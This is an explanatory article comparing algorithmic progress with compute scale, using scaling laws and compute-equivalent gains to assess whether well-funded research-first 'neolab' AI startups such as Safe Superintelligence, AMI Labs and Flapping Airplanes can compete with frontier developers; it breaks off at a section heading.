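# Research-first AI labs: can better algorithms compete with larger computing clusters?

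## How compute and algorithms are compared

Research-first AI labs are companies that plan to find a new way for machines to learn before, or instead of, building a large computing cluster. Investors have put tens of billions of dollars into them since 2024. Their larger rivals, the frontier developers, train the most capable models on the largest clusters; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Research-first labs are betting that a good enough method can make up for having much less compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train, test or run an AI system. Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that a chip performs.

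A better method may let a research-first lab do without a large cluster. It may also make large clusters more valuable, in which case the companies that already own or rent one stand to gain most. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a common unit for methods and machines, and they usually express an improvement in method as the amount of compute it saves.

Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on examples, was once cheap. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto used two gaming graphics cards to train AlexNet, the image classifier that persuaded much of the field to adopt deep learning. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010, or grown about a thousandfold every five years. GPT-3,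 the language model OpenAI released in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing. OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5, which did not follow the pattern, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity grew roughly 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

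### What a lab uses compute for

A lab spends compute on experiments, final training runs and inference. Experiments test ideas, mostly on models that the lab never releases. Engineers call some of these experiments "derisking runs" because they are rehearsals for a big run. The final training run produces the model that the company releases, and inference means running that model to answer customers' requests.

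The quoted cost of training a famous model usually covers only the final run, which is a small part of what the developer spends on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost of the final runs behind three companies' released models and compares it with each company's spending on research compute over a matching period. At OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, final runs took 9.6%. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax, which spent $141 million, and 12.3% at Z.ai, which spent $216 million. Both are much smaller Chinese developers. The rest of the spending went to experiments, generating training data and unreleased models.

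These figures are rough. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. The figures also measure dollars rather than FLOP, and experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Still, the pattern holds at all three companies, which differ in size by a factor of more than twenty.

Serving users takes a large share too, though often less than research. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute in 2025 at about half research and half inference. Anthropic devoted a larger share to research, spending about $4.1 billion on research compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026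 went to research and development and less than a third, by estimate, went to serving customers.

A lab without a product doesn't have to pay for serving users, and it can delay the final training run until it has something worth training, but it can't delay experiments.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how a model's error falls as compute, data and model size grow. Researchers obtain one by training a series of models of increasing size, plotting the error of each against the compute it took, and fitting a curve. They have found such curves for language models, and also, as Pilz and colleagues note, for protein structure prediction, acoustic modelling and recommendation systems. With compute as the only input, the simplest version is

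L = A / C^α

where L is the model's error (for a language model, its error in predicting the next word), C is the training compute, and A and α are constants that come from the fit.

If α were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would multiply the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. The next tenfold increase would remove 11% of the remaining error. To halve the error, a lab would need 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

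Fuller versions have separate terms for data and model size, and a floor below which the error cannot fall. Useful skills do not necessarily improve steadily as the error falls. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, which they define as a direct measure such as prediction error, from capabilities, such as the ability to write working code, which may appear abruptly as performance improves.

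Adding compute improves results so slowly that a modest improvement from any other source is equivalent to a large increase in compute, which explains much of the appeal of research-first labs. Under the formula above, a new method that cut the error by 11% on the same hardware would help as much as a cluster ten times the size.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The name is a little misleading because the usual measurements also include gains from better training data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, for example, counts algorithms, data quality and training techniques together. Most estimates have the compute needed falling several-fold a year, with wide error bars.

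For a single improvement, the corresponding measure is the compute-equivalent gain: the factor by which the improvement cuts the compute needed for the same performance. The term comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, who wanted to compare techniques that developers add after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Results for these techniques came from different tests in different units, so the group converted them all into training compute. The calculation runs as follows:

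1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C, without the new technique, and record its performance.
2. Do the same with compute C and the new technique, and record the higher performance.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that the old approach would need to reach that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the old approach would have needed five times the compute, the gain is 5.

An algorithmic improvement can help much more on some tests than on others. Davidson and colleagues found an extreme case in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned with examples and ratings from people. The tuning improved instruction following more than a 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but it gave no benefit on many other language tests. Toolformer, a small model that could use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3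 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, the gain was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in compute, but the result doesn't show whether Toolformer was any better at the many tasks where a calculator is no help. When a lab reports that its small model has beaten a much larger one, the significance of the result depends heavily on how many tests there were and who picked them.

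One way round the problem is to pool many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate one capability number for each model and one difficulty number for each benchmark. A model typically scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty number matches its capability number. The resulting ranking broadly agrees with users' experience, but it hides specialisation. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than their capability number predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images.

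Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the methods in use. If a frontier developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a small lab can afford only 10^24 FLOP, the small lab needs methods with a 30-fold compute-equivalent gain over the developer's to match its effective compute.

| Situation | Small lab's effective compute | Rival's effective compute | Gap |
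|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the old method | 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 | 30-fold |
| Small lab alone has a 10-fold gain | 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 3-fold |
| Small lab alone has a 30-fold gain | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | none |
| Both have the 30-fold gain | 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^26 | 30-fold |

The 30-fold gain is measured against the methods the rival uses now. If the rival's unpublished methods are already three times better than the published ones, a small lab that starts from published methods needs a 90-fold gain. The table's figures also hold only if a method helps equally at every size, but the gain from some improvements grows with compute.

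Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is hard to fit into this comparison. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT for about 3% of its training compute, an apparent gain of more than thirtyfold. But that figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities but doesn't give the developer of the largest model a way to go beyond them.

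### Saving money or building a stronger model

The last row of the table is a problem for a small lab. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of any improvement in efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, thanks to both cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model.

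In the example, the 30-fold method lets the small lab match its rival's old model with a thirtieth of the compute. If the rival learns the method and runs it at full size, the same formula (with α still at 0.05) gives its new model an error 16% lower than the small lab's, so the small lab is still behind. Pilz and colleagues conclude that, where everyone has access to the same improvements, the largest investors keep their lead even as older capabilities spread. They make an exception for tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget improves results very little and latecomers can catch up.

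In economic terms, the question is whether compute and algorithms are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other. For example, a well-insulated house needs less heating fuel. Inputs are complements if each is worth more when the other is plentiful. Lorries and drivers are complements, since a haulage firm with one lorry has little use for a tenth driver.

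Better methods can be substitutes for compute or complements to it, depending on the lab's goal. A lab with a fixed target, such as a model good enough to answer routine customer questions, can use a better method to rent fewer chips. For a lab that wants the strongest model it can build, the 30-fold method makes each FLOP as useful as thirty were before. If customers will pay for the extra capability, that lab has more reason to buy chips than it had without the method. Labs also use compute to find better methods. If an idea's benefit appears only in large experiments, a lab short of compute may never learn that the idea works.

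### Four meanings of "compete"

The question of whether a small lab can compete has no single answer, because people use the word for at least four different achievements.

Discovering a new method requires researchers and compute for experiments. A lab could do this without training a large model or serving customers.

A lab can also aim to match last year's best models cheaply. This requires no new discoveries, since the lab can copy published ideas or distil a stronger model, and the access effect helps it. Epoch AI expects capabilities that appear at the frontier to become widely available in less than a year.

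To lead the field, a lab must have the most capable model at a given date, while its rivals are also improving. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how developers with a tenth of the frontier's compute might close the gap by inventing methods faster, copying the leaders' innovations, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models (distillation). Only faster invention offers a chance of overtaking the leaders, since copying and distillation mainly help a lab catch up. A method that helps both sides equally leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

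Finally, a lab may compete in the sense of repaying its investors, which depends only loosely on how capable its models are compared with those of its rivals. A developer could lead on capability and lose money, or trail and make money by selling a cheaper model. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic took in $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, leaving about half of its revenue for everything else, including salaries. A research-first lab without a product has no such income. Its backers get their money back only if the lab later sells something or if someone buys the lab for more than they paid. A published discovery that every rival is free to use does not by itself lead to either.

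## The research-first labs and what each is trying to find

In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company whose only goal is to build superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, that is safe. SSI raised $1 billion within four months. By April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion, although it had no product and no public research plan. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI developers, dates the current wave of research-first labs from SSI's announcement. By the firm's figures, venture investors put less than $1 billion a quarter into model developers outside the frontier labs until early 2024, because the cost of catching up looked too high for a startup.

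The founders mostly came from the companies they now hope to overtake. According to Radical, more than 40 of them had worked at Google DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs combined. Some came straight from doctoral programmes at universities such as Stanford and Oxford and had never worked in industry. Anthropic itself began in 2021, when Dario and Daniela Amodei and five other researchers left OpenAI.

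Many researchers left because their employers had turned into product companies. Likomanova argues in *The Rise of Neolabs and The Talent Squeeze* that from 2018 to 2022, OpenAI and its peers worked much like today's new labs, and that ChatGPT changed their priorities. Contrary Research's profile of Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI executive Mira Murati started, quotes a former OpenAI employee: "People who like to do research are being forced to do product." About 20 of the lab's first 30 researchers came from OpenAI. Researchers also left because they wanted more compute. The venture firm Leonis Capital, in a report that appeared in Chinese as 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), describes researchers who strongly believe in an idea but whose employer's compute quota is too small to pursue it fully. Outside investors can pay for those experiments.

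### The word "neolab"

Journalists and investors call these companies neolabs. Latent Space's *The Agent Labs Thesis* credits the word to Stephanie Palazzolo, a reporter at the technology news site The Information, and says the investor Deedy Das helped spread it. Palazzolo defines neolabs as labs pursuing approaches to AI that OpenAI and Anthropic have overlooked. The word was in a headline by November 2025. *NeoLabs AI* (2025), by mesazona, reproduces a story by Palazzolo and Sri Muppidi, dated 12 November, called "Investors Chase Neolabs to Outflank OpenAI, Anthropic". In a later newsletter, Palazzolo wrote only that the labs were "dubbed neolabs", so someone else may have used the word first.

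Later writers have used "neolab" more loosely. Kate Clark of the Wall Street Journal wrote in January 2026 that neolabs put long-term research and new models ahead of immediate profits (reposted in Low (2026), *Billion-Dollar AI Startups With No Products, No Revenues, Eager Investors*). Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, says the name refers to a new generation of frontier labs. Likomanova even includes Mistral, a French developer that already sells its models. None of these definitions requires a lab to use little compute, and several of the best-known neolabs plan to use a great deal.

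### How many there are

The number of research-first labs depends on the definition and the date. Clark's sources put it "in the dozens" in January 2026. Later that year, Radical counted more than 40 labs, which had raised more than $40 billion since 2024 (Kotite and Rosenberg, *The Rise of NeoLabs*). Radical counts startups that focus on long-term technical breakthroughs, typically founded by people from leading industrial or academic groups. Of that money, $15 billion went to labs pursuing general intelligence, so more than half went to labs with narrower aims. Radical has a stake in the subject because it has invested in several of the labs, including World Labs and Periodic Labs.

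Rojas (2026), in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, reports a narrower count of 29 neolabs founded since June 2024, with $23 billion from venture investors. This count is weak evidence. Rojas doesn't say who made it or which labs it includes, and the article describes Radical's count as smaller than another analysis with 40 labs and $40 billion, when those are Radical's own figures.

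Even so, two careful counts could differ by this much. The June 2024 cut-off excludes Reflection AI, which was founded in March 2024 and has raised about $4.6 billion. The date of the count matters even more. Radical says funding for these labs has been doubling every two quarters, so a count of the same labs six months earlier could give half the total.

Leonis Capital has the broadest count, with 119 labs and $94.3 billion in funding since 2024, as 新浪科技 reported in September 2026. Its list includes Mistral and companies that build robots or search for new drugs. Leonis also sorted the labs by how much it costs to find out whether their research works. Only 35 of the 119 work on ideas that are relatively cheap to test, and they hold about 10% of the money. Most "neolab" funding therefore goes to labs whose ideas are expensive to test, though in robotics and drug discovery much of the expense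 is physical testing rather than compute.

### Eight labs and their bets

The table lists eight labs by what they are trying to find. The figures are the latest reported by early December 2026 unless marked with an earlier date.

| Lab | Founded | Founders | Trying to find | Money raised | Staff | Published or sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Sutskever, Gross, Levy | A new learning principle | About $8 billion | About 50 | Nothing |
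| Flapping Airplanes | Late 2025 | Ben Spector, Asher Spector, Smith | Training with less data; more work from each chip | About $1.2 billion | "A couple dozen" | No product |
| Flourish | — | Run by Reardon | Brain-inspired AI that uses less energy | Seeking about $500 million (May 2026) | — | — |
| AMI Labs | December 2025 | LeCun, Fung and others | World models | $1.03 billion | — | No product; research only in its first year |
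| Ineffable Intelligence | Late 2025 | Silver, Czarnecki, Espeholt, Oh | Learning from experience instead of human data | $1.1 billion | — | No product |
| Adaption Labs | By February 2026 | Hooker, Roy | Models that adapt without retraining | $50 million (February 2026) | — | Methods under study (February 2026) |
| Noeri | 2026 | Choi, Guestrin | Systems that improve on the job | $110 million | — | A system for companies and scientists |
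| Hiverge | By September 2025 | Alhussein Fawzi, Romera-Paredes, Hamza Fawzi | Automated search for algorithms | About $45 million | — | A search service; Airbus is a customer |

Leaving out Flourish, the labs in the table have raised about $11.5 billion between them, and SSI has about 70% of it.

### A new learning principle

SSI has the most money and has revealed the least. Sutskever thinks that current models generalise poorly to situations unlike their training examples, and is looking for a learning method that would fix this. On a podcast in November 2025, he spoke of "some ideas that I think are promising" but didn't promise that they would lead to a breakthrough, a product or revenue. Nobody outside the company can tell how the ideas work, or whether they would need less compute than current methods.

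Published figures for SSI's funding conflict. In *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, the forecasting company FutureSearch gives a total of about $8 billion, made up of $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026 and roughly $3 billion from earlier rounds. A separate FutureSearch forecast page dates those rounds to September 2024 ($1 billion) and April 2025 ($2 billion). Rojas attributes the whole $8 billion to Nvidia, probably by mistaking SSI's total for Nvidia's share. SSI has about 50 employees, so it has raised around $160 million per employee.

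### Less data and more work from each chip

Flapping Airplanes takes its name from the idea that AI should borrow from nature. Brothers Ben and Asher Spector founded it in San Francisco with Aidan Smith, and in January 2026 it had 11 employees, including an 18-year-old still at school. It recruits people who would otherwise have started a PhD or joined a trading firm, rather than competing for famous researchers. It raised $180 million in January and another $1 billion in October at a valuation of $6 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*.

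Flapping Airplanes is working on two largely unrelated problems. The first is sample efficiency, or how little data a system needs to learn a task. A large improvement would matter most in fields where data is scarce. The second is unused capacity in graphics chips. A chip runs a model's calculations as a series of small programs called kernels, and parts of the chip sit idle between kernels. The company is writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. Rojas describes the result as a "megakernel", a single program that keeps the chip busy by handling several kinds of work at once.

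Asher Spector told Bloomberg that 10% more performance from each chip would be "tremendously economically valuable". The figure was an example, and the company has not reported achieving it. A 10% gain is worth about $100 million to a company that spends a billion dollars on chips, but it barely narrows the gap for a small lab with a thirtieth of a rival's compute. The founders' plan to sell the technology to other AI companies therefore makes sense, because the customers with the most chips would gain the most. The benefit could be far larger if the data research works, but there is no public figure for it yet.

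Radical instead lists Flapping Airplanes under energy-based models. These models score complete candidate answers by how well they fit a set of constraints, then search for the answer with the best score. An ordinary language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The lab's founders have described their work in terms of data and chips, so it isn't clear how central energy-based models are to it.

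Other labs are pursuing efficiency in different ways. Flourish, run by Internet Explorer co-creator Thomas Reardon, was reportedly raising about $500 million in May 2026 for brain-inspired AI that uses less energy. Inception, founded by Stanford professor Stefano Ermon, raised $50 million in 2025 for diffusion models of text and code. These models draft a whole block of text and refine it over several passes, which can make better use of a chip than producing one token at a time. The promised benefit is mainly faster answers, which would not necessarily make training cheaper.

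### World models

A world model learns to predict the next state of an environment, much as a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. For example, if it is shown a video of a hand pushing a cup towards the edge of a table, it should predict that the cup will fall. A robot with a good world model could compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. Labs that work on world models believe that systems trained on text will reach a limit, and that learning from video, sensor readings and physical interaction will take AI beyond it.

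AMI Labs is the best-funded lab in the table. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, co-founded it in Paris in December 2025, and it raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. LeCun has said that human-level AI will not be built on large language models. The company is doing only research in its first year, according to 虎嗅网's survey of young AI companies with billion-dollar valuations, *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026).

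AMI's success would be hard to see on the usual rankings. FutureSearch's median forecast is that the lab will first have a frontier model in June 2039, but the forecast relies largely on rankings of language models, where FutureSearch acknowledges that AMI's work would hardly register. AMI is also betting on a better choice of what a model should predict, which would not necessarily save compute. Video takes up far more storage than text, and training a world model on enough of it could take as much compute as training a language model.

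### Learning from experience

In reinforcement learning, a system tries an action, receives a score, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. David Silver, who worked on this method at Google DeepMind for years, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn mainly this way. Silver calls human data a fossil fuel. In his view, language models compress and recombine what people already know, and a system has to learn from its own experience to discover something new. The approach follows the example of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy.

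The method needs a reliable score and an environment in which the system can try things using few resources. Radical's examples are winning at Go, solving an equation and getting a molecule to bind to its target. It is much harder to write a reliable score for a good business plan or a fair legal judgment. The system also needs compute to generate every game or simulation it learns from. Ineffable uses less human data, but may well need more compute as a result. Its $1.1 billion seed round was the largest in Europe's history, and in June 2026 the company announced that it would use one of the largest clusters of next-generation Nvidia chips on Google's cloud.

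### Models that keep adapting

Most models stop learning when training ends. Their weights, the billions of internal settings that training adjusts, stay fixed while people use the models. A company can adapt a model to a particular job by training it further on a smaller set of examples, which sometimes costs millions of dollars, or by writing detailed instructions, which may stop working when the next version comes out.

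Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy, who both previously worked at the AI company Cohere, founded Adaption Labs to find a cheaper way. Kahn describes two of the techniques they were studying in February 2026 that leave the main model's weights unchanged. In "on-the-fly merging", the system keeps a collection of small add-on models, each trained separately on a small dataset, and picks one to shape the main model's answer to a given question. "Dynamic decoding" changes the probabilities of the possible answers to suit the task at the last step, when the model chooses its output. The lab also wants systems to use more compute on hard questions than on easy ones.

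Hooker argues that this changes the economics of AI because initially training a large model is the most expensive use of compute. But both techniques start from an already trained model. They can reduce what a customer spends on adapting it, but they don't by themselves make the original training cheaper. Core Automation, founded by former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, is also working on continuous learning. Radical describes that group's goal more broadly, as models that update their own weights from a stream of experience without losing what they learned earlier.

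Noeri mainly changes how models are used. Two Stanford professors, Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, founded it in 2026 and raised $110 million in November (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*). Its system studies a company's data and working methods, then adjusts the instructions, tools and choice of model for each step, and sometimes the models themselves. A person approves each change. Choi told Bloomberg that the idea came partly from work with a Stanford microbiology and immunology team that wanted cheaper ways to use OpenAI's models. In that work, she said, a small model that had learned to use other models beat GPT-5. This suggests that good coordination can save money, but it is poor evidence that a lab can do without large models, since the small model relied on others.

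### Automated search for algorithms

Hiverge, in Cambridge, England, wants AI agents to invent new algorithms. Two of its founders, Alhussein Fawzi and Bernardino Romera-Paredes, previously ran the AlphaTensor project at DeepMind. AlphaTensor was the first AI system to discover faster ways of multiplying matrices, which is most of the computation in a neural network. Hiverge emerged from stealth in September 2025 with $5 million and raised another $40 million in December 2026 (Dina, 2026, *DeepMind alumni raise $40M for algorithm-hunting startup Hiverge*).

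Hiverge's customer defines what counts as success, such as a lower cost or a faster response, and the conditions in which the algorithm has to work. Agents then propose many algorithms and test them. The system keeps the strongest, combines and alters them, and tests the next generation. Hiverge has used this process to help Airbus improve how its observation satellites choose which images to take while moving as little as possible.

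Such a search is practical when each test is quick, as it can be for a satellite schedule. If the candidates are new ways to train a language model, each test is a training run, which is much slower. Hiverge has mostly avoided that problem. Fawzi says the greatest economic value lies in algorithms tailored to individual companies, not in better general-purpose ones. Tailoring algorithms is a plausible business for a lab with $45 million, but it could succeed without producing a new way for machines to learn.

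Other neolabs want to automate AI research itself. Radical names Recursive and Inherent among the companies whose models would propose improvements to their own design and help build the next generation. Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean and others founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 with the wider aim of speeding up science with AI. It had raised $1.2 billion and hired 43 people by early December, according to a Financial Times report listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. FutureSearch expects it to use other companies' frontier models, at least at first.

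### Neolabs that are not compute-light

Radical estimates that compute for training and running models accounts for well over half of a typical neolab's spending. A lab that raised $1.1 billion and spent 60% of it on compute over three years would have about $220 million a year for compute. That is roughly what the Chinese developer Z.ai spent on research compute in the period that Denain and Wu examined, and less than a twentieth of what OpenAI spent in 2024. The lab would be compute-light by the standards of frontier developers, though most university groups could never afford its budget.

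Some prominent neolabs intend to spend far more. Reflection AI, which develops models whose weights anyone can download, employs about 230 people and rents computing from SpaceX for $150 million a month, according to FutureSearch. Six months of that rent is $900 million, about a tenth of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026. Thinking Machines Lab has an agreement with Nvidia for chips that will draw at least a gigawatt of power, starting in early 2027. SSI and Nvidia say their agreement will raise SSI's compute about tenfold.

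FutureSearch's median forecasts of computing capacity at the end of 2028 are 0.9 gigawatts for Thinking Machines Lab, 0.29 for SSI and 0.028 for AMI Labs. OpenAI is building towards about ten. Even the largest neolab would have less than a tenth of OpenAI's planned capacity, and AMI would have about a thirtieth as much as Thinking Machines Lab. Reflection, Thinking Machines Lab and now SSI are trying to narrow the gap by buying or renting chips. If one of them builds a leading model, it will show that a new company can still reach the frontier with a good team and billions of dollars, but it will be much weaker evidence on whether a better algorithm can substitute for a large cluster. Adaption Labs, Noeri and Hiverge, each with funding of $110 million or less, come closer to testing that, although two of the three build on existing models and Hiverge mostly works on other problems.

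### What they have published

An outsider judging a claim of greater efficiency needs to see the old and new methods on the same tests, along with the compute or data each used. Very few of these labs have published such a comparison. Rojas reports that SSI has released no research or product since 2024. *The Virgin Unicorns*, a May 2026 list of highly valued AI companies, has "None" in the product column for SSI, Reflection and Ineffable, and also for Project Prometheus, a company co-founded by Jeff Bezos that had raised $16.2 billion.

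Reflection released a model, Beam 1.0, on 16 October 2026. It scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks, when the fifth-best model scored 54. The score shows how far Reflection is from the frontier, but without figures for the compute behind each model, we can't tell whether Reflection's methods are more or less efficient than other labs'.

Revenue figures provide little more information. Only 16 of the 119 labs in Leonis Capital's data disclose any revenue, and in the narrower count that Rojas cites, fewer than 35% of the labs have something to sell. 虎嗅网 found one profitable company, a maker of robotic hands, among nine AI companies that reached a billion-dollar valuation within six months of their founding in 2026.

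## The case for research first

Research-first labs have published little, so the case for them still rests mainly on argument. Sutskever made the fullest public argument in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *We’re moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). He says that researchers tried one idea after another from 2012 to 2020. From then until about 2025, companies mostly scaled up a single recipe, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Now, he says, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers."

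The argument has four premises. Scaling current methods brings diminishing returns. Good human data is finite. People learn from far less data than models do, so better methods must exist. When every company is scaling the same methods, a new idea is worth more than a larger cluster. Even if AI needs new methods, it doesn't follow that small labs will find them, or that the methods will need less compute.

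### Shrinking returns

Sutskever accepts that a hundred times more compute would make a difference but doubts that it would transform AI. Scaling laws imply something similar. With the exponent of 0.05 used earlier, a hundredfold increase in compute cuts the error by only about 21%.

Developers have known about diminishing returns since 2020, when, as *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) notes, they appeared in the research that established scaling laws for language models. Developers kept scaling because a small drop in error can give a model much more useful abilities. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* cites measurements by METR, an independent evaluator, showing that the length of research engineering tasks models could complete doubled every seven months. New training methods contributed to that growth as well as compute,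 but the growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress was running out.

Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a method that gets little information from each unit of compute. The model writes a long chain of reasoning, and often the only feedback is whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calculates that if the chain is longer than 10,000 tokens, the model gains less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. The hardest tasks need the longest chains, so the model learns the least per token from them.

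Sutskever expects value functions to help. A value function estimates, partway through a task, how well the task is going. For example, a chess player who carelessly loses a piece knows the move was bad without finishing the game. But Sutskever adds that a system can learn the same things more slowly without a value function, so a developer with enough compute could manage without one.

Sutskever considers poor generalisation the fundamental weakness of models, and SSI is trying to fix it. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and is likely to have the better career. Sutskever thinks poor generalisation would explain why models did so well on difficult tests in 2025 while having much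 less effect on the economy.

According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), Sutskever clarified his position on X three days after the interview appeared. He wrote that current methods would keep bringing improvements and progress wouldn't stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. This claim is easier to defend but harder to test, because almost any amount of progress by frontier developers is compatible with it.

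### Small models that beat larger ones

Sara Hooker, the co-founder of Adaption Labs, offers evidence that is easier to check. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Hooker cites Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (weights) that outperforms the 180-billion-parameter Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which beats BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% of the parameters. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, and found that compact models consistently beat larger, older ones.

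Hooker credits several techniques with improving models at little extra training cost: tuning them on example instructions and on people's preferences, training them on the outputs of stronger models (distillation), getting them to reason step by step, and letting them look up documents.

However, the comparisons are based on parameter counts, and a smaller model doesn't necessarily take less compute to train. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model with a twentieth of the parameters uses as much compute if it trains on twenty times as many tokens. Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 for each parameter in the 8B version. Small models take little compute to run, but Meta saved less compute in training than the difference in size from Falcon suggests.

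The larger model in each pair is also the older one, so the pairs show that methods and data improved, but not that size has stopped helping. Showing that would require comparing large and small models from the same date. In *The changing space of optimization*, a 2025 lecture, Hooker acknowledges that the largest models rank higher on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. A frontier developer can also apply most of the techniques on Hooker's list to a larger model.

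Hooker's point about prediction is stronger. Scaling laws reliably predict only the error in pre-training, and performance on actual tasks often follows irregular curves. Even the predictions of error can be wrong. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when researchers derived them from small models. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue that researchers can test the claim that errors fall predictably with compute, but they can't test the claim that new abilities will emerge as errors fall, because nobody specifies which abilities or when.

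If nobody can predict which abilities a larger model will gain, an investor in a giant cluster has reason to worry. But nobody can rule out new abilities either. A small lab may be in a worse position than a large one, because it can only afford small models and has to base its predictions on them.

### Finite data

Companies can build more computing clusters, but they have only one internet to draw text from. "The data is very clearly finite," Sutskever says of pre-training. Developers usually enlarge the model and the dataset in about equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires about ten times as much text. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, developers of leading open models already train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. Another hundredfold increase in compute would require 150 to 400 trillion.

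In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the research organisation Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A developer may need more text like the text it already has (quantity), better examples of the same skills (quality) or examples of skills missing from its data (coverage). For instance, a dataset may contain many finished financial models but no record of how an analyst builds one. Forethought thinks limits on quantity and quality already reduce the gains from pre-training somewhat.

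Developers have found several ways around the shortage. Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on that much new text. In a 2025 experiment by Yang and colleagues, which the LessWrong essay describes, a model learned to write new documents related to ones already in its training data. Adding these documents gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given. Companies also pay experts to demonstrate their work, and reinforcement learning produces new data whenever a model solves a problem. Forethought says that the shortage of good internet text held back progress in 2025, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

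Patel doubts these methods will work everywhere. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he argues that a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming task at once, each in its own copy of the software. They can't all practise buying things on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build replicas of shopping sites, but they can't replicate an election or a court case and run it a thousand times.

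The shortage is therefore a good reason to look for new methods, but it doesn't clearly favour labs with little compute, because most of the remedies use extra compute to make up for missing data. Sutskever himself says developers now reportedly use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

### How much less data people need

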